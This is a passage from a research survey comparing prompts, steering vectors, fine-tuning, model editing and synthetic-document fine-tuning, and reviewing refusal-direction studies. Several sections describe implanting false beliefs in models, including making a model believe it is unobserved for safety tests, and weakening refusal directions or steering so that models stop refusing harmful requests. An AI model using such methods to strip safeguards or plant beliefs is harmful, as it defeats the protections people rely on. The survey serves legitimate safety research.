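For the developer who wants her assistant to admit uncertainty, λ probably matters more than the limit on new skills. The assistant can already write "I'm not sure", so her instruction only has to make it do so more often. But every new message competes with that instruction for the model's attention.

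### A change the model computes for itself

A prompt pulls a model's activations toward a vector, much as steering does. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this effect by having a model answer with an instruction in its prompt, running the same answer through the model without the instruction, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When the instruction told Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector can't vary from token to token in this way, which is consistent with its poor imitations of Marie Curie in Bas and Novak's tests. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a steering method that sets its strength at each token from that token's activation. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

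The same effect can be written as a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the feed-forward part of a layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W. If that input is z without the prompt and z + d with it, then

W(z + d) = (W + W d zᵀ / ‖z‖²) z

The prompt therefore has exactly the same effect as adding a rank-1 matrix to W. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend the result to every token position and to later layers, though they checked it only on simple regression tasks.

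The addition resembles a ROME edit, but it depends on z. The model recomputes it for every token, and it disappears when the prompt is removed. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it gives no reason to expect a prompt and a trained weight change to generalize equally far.

### Three examples in place of post-training

An early and influential argument for prompts was about *base models*, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version token by token. At 77.7% of positions in the chat model's answers, the chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. The remaining differences were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and became rarer as the answer went on.

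The URIAL method tries to supply this style through a prompt, without any training. It puts a general instruction and three fixed sample answers, 1,011 tokens in total, before every question. One sample answer lists sources of renewable energy. Another replies to a user who asks about torturing a friend who stole money, offering comfort and suggesting better options.

OpenAI's models then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 when fine-tuned. Llama 2 70B also scored higher with URIAL, at 4.74 compared with 4.67, but the smaller Llama 2 7B scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still need fine-tuning.

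Within months, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that the method usually scored lower than full post-training on MT-Bench. Each question in that test has a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, post-trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
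|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Some of URIAL's success came from its settings for choosing the next token. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with them.

Adding more good examples helped up to about 20 or 30. But each example was a single question and answer, and adding more of them made the models worse at follow-ups, eventually worse than with no prompt. The models had apparently learned the single exchange as part of the pattern. Fine-tuning on the same examples did carry over to follow-ups. Extending the three examples to two exchanges each raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

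The effect of the examples depended on more than their style. Llama's first answers scored 6.25 without examples and 7.81 with six well-chosen ones. When Zhao and colleagues paired each sample answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13.

The models in both studies are long out of date, but the results are still evidence that a short prompt can supply much of an assistant's manner. They also suggest that something as incidental as the length of the sample conversations can determine where the prompt's effect stops.

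### Drift in long conversations

A model may follow its prompt at first and then gradually stop, which researchers call *drift*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as replying only in French. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction markedly less within eight rounds and increasingly followed its partner's instead. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

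Li and colleagues suspected that drift occurred because the prompt was losing attention. If every token got an equal share, a 1,000-token prompt would get half the attention in a text of 2,000 tokens and a tenth in a text of 10,000. In the LLaMA2-7B attention head they plotted, the prompt's share instead stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Drift and lost attention occurred together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Forcing the model to attend more to its prompt did reduce drift, and it harmed the model's other abilities less than two alternative remedies did.

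Later work suggests that the topic matters too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models without a system prompt, so they measured drift in behavior learned during post-training. They had each model play 275 characters and recorded its average activations for each one. They then subtracted the average over all characters from the average for the model's normal replies. The difference is a direction, the *Assistant Axis*, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual manner.

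In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects, the models stayed near their normal position when helping with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. Length still has an indirect effect, since people seldom open a conversation with their most emotional message.

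Moving away from the normal position is not harmful in itself. The characters "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from it, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. Models close to their normal position, however, very rarely gave harmful answers. Lu and colleagues therefore set a minimum τ for the activation h along the axis v, where v has length 1:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this method changes only activations below the minimum τ, raising them to τ. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

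Drift can also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's token probabilities at turn t diverged from those of GPT-4.1 working toward the same goal. They called this divergence D and fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, D tends to fall when high and rise when low, so it settles near −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and restating the user's goal twice during the conversation lowered it to 17.6.

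The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns. The fitted line is weak evidence by itself, since random noise around a slowly rising trend would also make b negative. The measured divergence is better evidence. It stayed in a fairly narrow range from early turns to late ones in simulated customer-service conversations. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a decline over eight rounds could end at a stable level. But a chatbot can stop drifting and still break its instruction, for example by settling into replying in French half the time.

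### Reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested reminders on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four models rated the student's behavior on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire.

No method stopped the drift completely. Repeating the full description of the character reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. Intervening only after the ratings showed drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. The largest reduction, 87%, came from a separate model that looked up which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific correction.

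The 87% may overstate the benefit. The model that wrote the corrections received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure drift, so its corrections could improve the score without making the character more consistent in other ways. Even so, naming the specific fault seems promising. The medical developer might do better to tell the model "you just gave a dose without saying how sure you were" than to repeat her original instruction.

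### When the prompt disappears

The many examples of the prompted behavior in a long conversation might keep it going without the prompt. A software fault led Fraile Navarro (2026) to test this in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*. An agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to talk about Paul as if he were someone else. The software supplied Paul's description only at the start of a session, so when the session resumed, the model received the earlier conversation without the description.

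In the main experiment, the model handled between one and 15 automated check-in messages and then a message from the user. It kept its persona, Paul, in all 20 sessions where the persona description was present at every turn. Without the description, it failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by answering the user with an automated acknowledgment or treating Paul as a third party. A single check-in was enough to cause this. But the model kept the persona in all 20 sessions where a conversation with a person, full of references to the persona, replaced the check-ins. Restoring the description brought the persona back in all ten sessions where this was tried.

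An agent could lose the description without this showing in the conversation. When the user objected, 13 of the 37 failing agents went back to conversing normally. In a follow-up test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered like this who was speaking. One of 18 answered as Paul and the other 17 identified themselves as Claude, while all 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul. He drew up the categories used for these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result, with none of the 18 answering as Paul against 15 of the 17.

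The study covers one model and one persona, and the software's own system prompt stayed in place, competing with Paul's. Even so, the study shows that a prompt works only if the software supplies it every time, and that a normal-looking conversation doesn't prove the software has done so.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

When a prompt contains a false fact, a model may use the fact but add that the prompt supplied it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train this habit away. They want models with false beliefs for safety tests, for example to see how a model acts when it believes that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can implant such beliefs but needs a new training run for each set of facts. Their method, *prompt-conditioned SDF*, needs only one run:

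1. A language model invents about 10,000 false facts, and other models write documents that treat them as true.
2. The researchers put each fact in a labeled field, or tag, ahead of its documents and train Qwen3-8B to predict the documents.
3. They mix in some true facts, so that the tag doesn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests with no tag or an irrelevant one, so that the model otherwise stays the same.
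4. After training, they put a fact the model has never seen in the tag.

The main version used more than half a million training texts about 1,025 facts. Only the last step, which adds a new belief with one sentence, needs little data.

Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief if it acted on the fact given in the prompt and never named the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model's belief rate was 9%. Training on 100 facts raised it to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets. The original model's rate was low partly because of how belief was defined. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of answers, but did so without citing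 the prompt in only 8% of all answers.

The trained model often inferred the consequences of the facts. In one case, the tag contained the claims that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the model was asked how high Canada's capital is. On questions like this, it did nearly as well as a model trained with SDF on that single fact, except for events after its original training data ended. On practical tasks such as debugging code, it cited the prompt far more often.

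When a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact, the trained model kept affirming it more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained by SDF on that single fact.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that treated the fact as true without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further and matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. Under repeated objections, the rate also rose but remained below that of ordinary SDF.

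That extra training makes the belief rate harder to interpret. A model that has absorbed a fact gets full reward, but so does one that treats the fact as an instruction and has learned to leave the prompt out of its answers, so the training can produce either. Before this training, an answer that didn't cite the prompt was some evidence of belief, because nothing had specifically rewarded leaving it out. Afterwards, the model may leave it out only because doing so was rewarded. Sutradhar and Roger measured belief on different kinds of questions from those they trained on, which guards against a habit tied to particular questions but not against a general habit of omitting the prompt.

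They therefore also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the model's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false fact from the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly in the lens's output. In the trained models, these words appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts, even after reinforcement learning. The lens result is better evidence than the belief rate because the training never rewarded it. But the researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, and training may have moved any remaining sign of disbelief to where the lens can't detect it.

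## Which method generalizes best when they are tested side by side?

Most studies so far test one method at a time, on different models and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. A fair ranking would require producing the same behavior with a prompt, a steering vector, a few training examples and a weight edit, then running the same tests on all four. No study seems to have done this. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' experiments on moral behavior come close, since they cover model editing, fine-tuning and a plain instruction, but not steering.

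Several studies compare two or three of the methods. In most of them, prompting generalizes best as long as nobody argues with the model. The second-best method depends on the task, the model and how the researchers define success.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of methods for editing facts. They tried to implant 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd, in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time, using a prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

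| Kind of claim | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Some of its training data |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
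| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

Results on the most recent events are weak evidence for any method. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the unedited model often assigned a higher probability to the false version than to the true one.

All three methods got a fair amount of tuning. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on one of their tests. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of each claim into one-sentence edits. SDF took the most work:

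1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and add an ordinary web page for every synthetic one.
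4. They fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict all of this text except the tag.

The tasks used to measure reach depend on the claim without mentioning it. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and ambiguous answers did not count. Prompting and SDF both did well on practical tasks, rough estimates and questions about consequences, except when the claim was blatantly false. One model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

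AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. This is partly because the method suits short associations, such as a country and its capital, and these claims are longer. For example, one false claim was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an abortion amendment in 2022, when they actually rejected it. An edit about the margin has to mention the state, the year and the subject so that the model can connect it to the other edits, but the extra words blur the internal representation that the method rewrites. The comparison therefore puts AlphaEdit at a greater disadvantage than a test with simple facts would, although edited models miss many consequences of simple facts too.

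### Beliefs under challenge

Prompting lost its advantage when the researchers challenged the models. When they told the models to distrust their recent training, belief in the claims fell sharply in the prompted models but only slightly in the SDF models. In debates with another model, prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models tended to defend it and cite details from the synthetic documents. AlphaEdit also failed these tests.

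Prompting probably does badly here because a prompt leaves the original fact in the weights, and in the challenge the model is asked to rely on what it learned before. In a related test, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It answered direct questions as if it believed the claim, but mostly stopped when asked to examine its own reasoning. SDF models kept answering as if they believed it, so they were probably doing more than pretending.

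Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six claims in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the model's belief in the claims. In one case, the model wrote that the usual advice is to bake a cake at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

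SDF's main weakness was with blatant falsehoods, which often did not hold up when the model was challenged. The lower the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer, the less well SDF worked. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. An implant counted as successful if the probe classified both the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting and SDF each succeeded with most claims, again except for the blatantly false ones. By this measure, a prompted model appears to believe what it is told, even though it gives up the belief when challenged.

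The two methods did differ on a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects to tell truth from falsehood, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. With either method, the probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Those it missed had all been implanted with SDF, and they included all of the SDF claims about recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

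The paper's summary describes prompted claims as internally distinct from real knowledge, which is true only of this second test.

### Why SDF generalizes, and what it costs

Document variety seems to account for much of how far SDF generalizes. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well as the others, but did much worse on tasks that relied on the claim without asking about it. Testing only direct questions would therefore miss most of the benefit of varied documents.

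The apparent credibility of the documents mattered much less. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing the experts, made almost no difference. A small weight change could be enough with more training. A rank-1 LoRA addition did much worse than rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but it implanted the claims strongly after ten.

Even without the web pages, SDF uses 40,000 documents per claim, which is well outside the low-data range. These documents total about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per claim to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a much smaller set worked about as well for the same total amount of training. But belief in one blatant falsehood dropped from 80% to 50% with 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

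SDF can also cause spillover. After the researchers implanted a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model brought the drug up in advice about careers in health policy. The tag and the web pages are meant to limit this. The model always sees the tag before a synthetic document but never has to predict it, so it can learn to bring up the subject mainly when the tag is present. Even with both measures, SDF models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

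### The same data in a prompt or in training

SDF used far more text than the prompts it was compared with, so Slocum and colleagues' results don't show how prompting and training compare when both use the same data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and asked it multiple-choice questions about what followed from them. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts interfered with the model's answers.

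Most of the facts used invented words, so the model couldn't already know them. For instance, if the documents state that femp are more dangerous than glon, the model should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was widest on an existing dataset about fictional celebrities. Training examples gave a name followed by a description. In the test, the model had to supply the name from the description. With the data in its prompt, the model answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right because it always picked names that had ended sentences in training. Prompting also did better on the invented comparisons and on syllogisms, which derive a third statement from two others, but by smaller margins.

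Fine-tuning did better when the facts were related to one another. In a dataset of 110 invented categories, modeled on real animals and objects, the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. Prompting still had a moderate advantage overall. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the documents.

Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence and draw conclusions by linking each document to the rest, and they added the results to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better on several others. Like the varied documents in SDF, the additions state consequences that the model would otherwise have to work out. They also include reversals, which some of the tests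 measure, so part of the improvement comes from teaching the consequences directly and doesn't show that fine-tuning itself generalizes further.

The facts in these tests were new to the model and did not contradict anything it had learned in training. Cohen and colleagues found that a sentence in the prompt also beat ROME when the new fact contradicted the model's existing knowledge, which is a harder task for a prompt.

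### Twenty-three methods on the same concepts

AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, is the forerunner of today's comparisons of behavioral edits. It tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts that the models had to work into their answers. Prompting controlled the models best, and fine-tuning came second. It measured side effects only by checking whether the answers were fluent and still followed the user's instruction.

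Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, extended this approach in October 2026 with a test suite called SteerScope. They ran 23 methods on two versions of Gemma 2, with two and nine billion weights. For each concept, the full training set held 72 pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. A language model graded each new answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

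O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any grade is zero. An answer that expresses the concept clearly and fluently but is only loosely relevant gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. One that ignores the instruction completely gets nothing, however well it expresses the concept.

To test reach, they built every edit from English data and then gave the model the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. If ΔO is the improvement in the overall score over the unedited model in the same language, then

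retention = (average ΔO in the four other languages) / (ΔO in English)

On the smaller model, steering with a plain difference of averages raised the score by 0.219 in English and 0.101 in other languages, a retention of 0.46 of the English gain. In the table, "adaptive steering" is Heyman and Vandeputte's method applied at every layer. It sets the steering strength separately for each token.

| Method | English gain, 2B | Retention, 2B | English gain, 9B | Retention, 9B |
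|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Adaptive steering | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Difference-of-averages steering | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The figures for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model, compared with 50 for the other methods. Retention varies much less among these five methods on the 9B model, so the ranking by retention on the 2B model may not apply to larger models.

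Retention also reflects damage to relevance and fluency, so it is not simply the share of the behavior that carries over. On the 2B model, the plain steering vector raised the concept grade by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, so its reach was intact. But its spillover more than doubled, with the loss of relevance growing from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. With full fine-tuning, by contrast, the effect on the concept grade fell from 1.17 to 0.88, while the loss of relevance stayed the same.

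Changing the language is also a fairly mild test, because the instructions were translations of one another, the concepts were the same, and every conversation was a single question and answer.

### Side effects and small training sets

SteerScope combines eleven measures of side effects, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. It divides each loss by the range of its scale and averages the results, so a value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. At the strength that gave the best overall score, adaptive steering's side effects averaged 0.11 on the small model and 0.12 on the large one.

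Some steering methods expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt, but all of those also caused more side effects on average. This result hardly depends on how much weight each measure gets. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both expression and side effects. When they drew weightings that mostly counted a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the small model and 92% for the large one. A developer who needs stronger expression than the prompt gives may accept the extra side effects.

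The ranking changes when training data is scarce. With 24 labeled answers per concept instead of 144, LoRA improved the 2B model's overall score by 0.39, and the plain steering vector improved it by only 0.03. On the 9B model, the vector did better than LoRA, with a gain of 0.21 compared with 0.09. The prompt, which needs no training examples, improved the score by 0.79 on the 2B model and 1.06 on the 9B model. The researchers chose each method's strength using the full dataset, so some methods might have done better with a strength chosen for the smaller one.

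### When steering beats LoRA

Two other studies report that steering can beat LoRA on small datasets. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trained four models on 11 tasks with ten sample answers for each. Their method keeps a fixed steering direction d but computes the strength from the activation h:

h′ = h + (c·[h, 1]) d

Here [h, 1] is the activation with the number 1 added at the end, and c is a vector learned from the ten answers. If every entry of c except the last is zero, this is ordinary steering at a fixed strength. The table shows average accuracy on new prompts from the same task, for ten of the tasks.

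| Model | Context-dependent steering | LoRA | Fixed-strength steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3% | 78.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4% | 77.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 82.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3% | 62.4% | 52.5% |

Context-dependent steering did best on three of the four models, while ordinary steering did worse than LoRA on all four. The steering methods also had up to 200 extra prompts, labeled by whether they contained the concept, which LoRA did not use. These labels take much less work to produce than sample answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction that just described the task averaged 86.8%, about the same as context-dependent steering.

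The eleventh task was to stop refusing harmful requests. LoRA succeeded on only 1% or 2% of the test prompts, compared with 39% to 76% for fixed-strength steering. Training with LoRA on this task also lowered average accuracy across all 11 tasks by 45 to 67 points. The training probably damaged the models' general abilities, so this result is weak evidence of what LoRA can do.

More data narrowed the gap. With 100 sample answers per task, context-dependent steering beat LoRA by about one point on two models and scored below it on the other two. With 450 sample answers, steering again beat LoRA on all four models, by one to four points.

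*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared steering with LoRA on truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a *query* from the current token with that earlier token's *key*. The paper's steering method adds the steering vector to the queries, after removing the parts of the vector that would draw attention away from the tokens the model most relies on.

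| Method | Truthfulness score | Average on four tests of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Query steering with harmful parts removed | 65.9 | 55.5 |

Steering queries, with or without this correction, beat LoRA on truthfulness at every training set size the researchers tried, and LoRA damaged general ability more as the set grew. But they tested only one LoRA configuration and describe it as a reference point, not an exhaustive comparison.

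These results conflict with SteerScope less than they seem to, partly because the tasks differ. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, fixed-strength steering made models use elaborate vocabulary with 69% to 93% accuracy, compared with 20% to 67% for LoRA. But for translation into Chinese and French, LoRA scored 97% or 98% on the three larger models, and fixed-strength steering scored about 50%. Fixed-strength steering suits a style that runs through the whole answer, as Bas and Novak's results on personality traits also suggest.

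The results also depend on steering strength. Luo and colleagues used the strength that gave the best score on the target behavior, regardless of its effect on other abilities, which helps explain why CAA scored so high on truthfulness and damaged other abilities so much. SteerScope's score penalizes irrelevant and broken answers, so it favors weaker steering. The steering methods also differ greatly. The successful ones in all three studies mostly learn when to steer or which parts of a vector to leave out, while the plain difference of averages does well on some styles and behaviors and badly on much else.

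Neither small-data study shows much about how far the methods generalize, since both mainly tested new prompts from the same tasks. In one experiment, however, Luo and colleagues varied the length of the text, using a vector that makes the model put its whole answer in quotation marks. Compliance fell from 88.5% in texts of 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000 with ordinary query steering, and from 84.6% to 71.6% with the corrected vector.

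The developer with 20 medical examples might do as well with a steering vector as with LoRA, because hedging is more like a style than like translation. But she wants the assistant to hedge only when it is unsure, and a vector at a fixed strength pushes toward doubt on every question. She would probably need to vary the strength by question or use a written instruction.

### The methods compared

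The table combines these comparisons with the earlier evidence on each method. Its entries come from different models and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Retention figures are for SteerScope's four other languages. An empty cell means that none of these studies tested that property.

| Method | Reach | Resistance | Persistence | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt prefix | Strong for facts; retention 0.95 to 1.00 | Weak for facts | | Low |
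| Steering vector | Retention 0.46 to 0.88 for a plain difference of averages; can fade in long texts | | Partial: an honesty vector removed about half of the misalignment from later training | Often high, and rises with strength |
| Few-example fine-tuning | Retention 0.92 to 0.94 for LoRA, 0.68 to 0.83 for full fine-tuning; weak on reversed facts | | Weak in one case: about 120 corrective examples nearly removed misalignment | Varies widely with task and settings |
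| Model editing | Weak | Weak | Partial: AlphaEdit's success fell from 93% to between 50% and 58% after LoRA training | Often damages related facts |
| SDF (not low-data) | Strong, except for blatant falsehoods | Strong, except for blatant falsehoods | | Brings up the implanted subject too often |

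## What do refusal-direction studies show about how safety behavior is stored?

Refusing dangerous requests is one of the most closely studied safety behaviors in language models, and developers teach it with far more data than the small edits discussed so far use. Researchers can turn refusal up or down by changing a single direction in a model's activations. People often cite this finding as evidence that safety training is shallow, but it concerns how much of the model controls refusal, and we can't infer from it alone in which situations the model will refuse.

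### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They found one *refusal direction* in each model by comparing its average activations for harmful and harmless requests, a method also used to make steering vectors. Weakening the activations along this direction reduced refusal of harmful requests, and strengthening them made the model refuse harmless ones.

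Strengthening the direction produced refusals even of harmless requests, which makes the evidence much stronger. It shows that the direction's influence on refusal must be more specific than carrying something refusal depends on, such as information about the topic. If only weakening had worked, that might have been the explanation.

Subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one direction, so these experiments couldn't have revealed whether there were more. They also don't show what the direction represents, which could be danger, a decision to decline, or just words like "sorry".

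### A few directions instead of one

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. A direction counted if strengthening it steadily raised the chance of refusal, and if weakening it reduced refusal of harmful requests while barely changing answers to harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, the region is a *cone*:

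{ λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0 }

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Every direction in that quarter, such as (0.6, 0.8), would control refusal.

The researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, especially in small models. Five dimensions are still very few in models whose activations hold between about 1,500 and 5,000 numbers, so the result supports a few refusal directions instead of one, but doesn't show that refusal is spread throughout the model.

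Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that had almost no effect on how strongly the model represented the others. They found several, and in the smallest Gemma model, weakening four or more of them together reduced refusal further than weakening the original direction did. One possible explanation is that the model adds up several signals and refuses when the total passes a threshold. Raising or lowering any one signal could then move the total across the threshold.

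The search may have missed mechanisms that work differently, because it optimized all the directions toward the same sample answers, which the researchers had generated using the original refusal direction. It can also find directions that control refusal in an experiment but play little part in ordinary use. The researchers did show that text in the prompt can suppress one of the new directions, but they had optimized that text to do so.

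### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. These included refusals of requests that involved hate speech or help with crimes, were too vague to answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular.

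Strengthening any of the directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones, at about the same rate. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. A direction made from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while one made from vague requests led to short expressions of confusion.

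The main scores exaggerate the similarity because they come from strengths at which most directions made the model refuse almost everything. Any strong push toward refusal would look the same at those strengths. The scores at lower strengths are better evidence, and they also show the directions following broadly the same trade-off, although the directions for requests that weren't dangerous took effect more gradually. In at least one exception, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed how often Qwen refused, even at the reported strength.

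The differences between the directions were clearer when they were weakened. In Gemma, weakening any single direction reversed at most 14% of refusals on a combined test covering all the categories, while weakening a direction made from a mixture of all 11 reversed 81%. Joad and colleagues also write that weakening a safety direction made most safety refusals disappear, which is hard to reconcile with the reversal rate of under 2% they report for Gemma on the combined test.

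A component shared by all 11 directions would explain much of this. Suppose each direction dᵢ is an equal mixture of a common core s and a part of its own, uᵢ:

dᵢ = √½ s + √½ uᵢ

where s and all the uᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Any two of these directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured, and each has a similarity of 0.71 to the core. In the average of all 11, the separate parts largely wash out, and the similarity to the core rises to 0.96.

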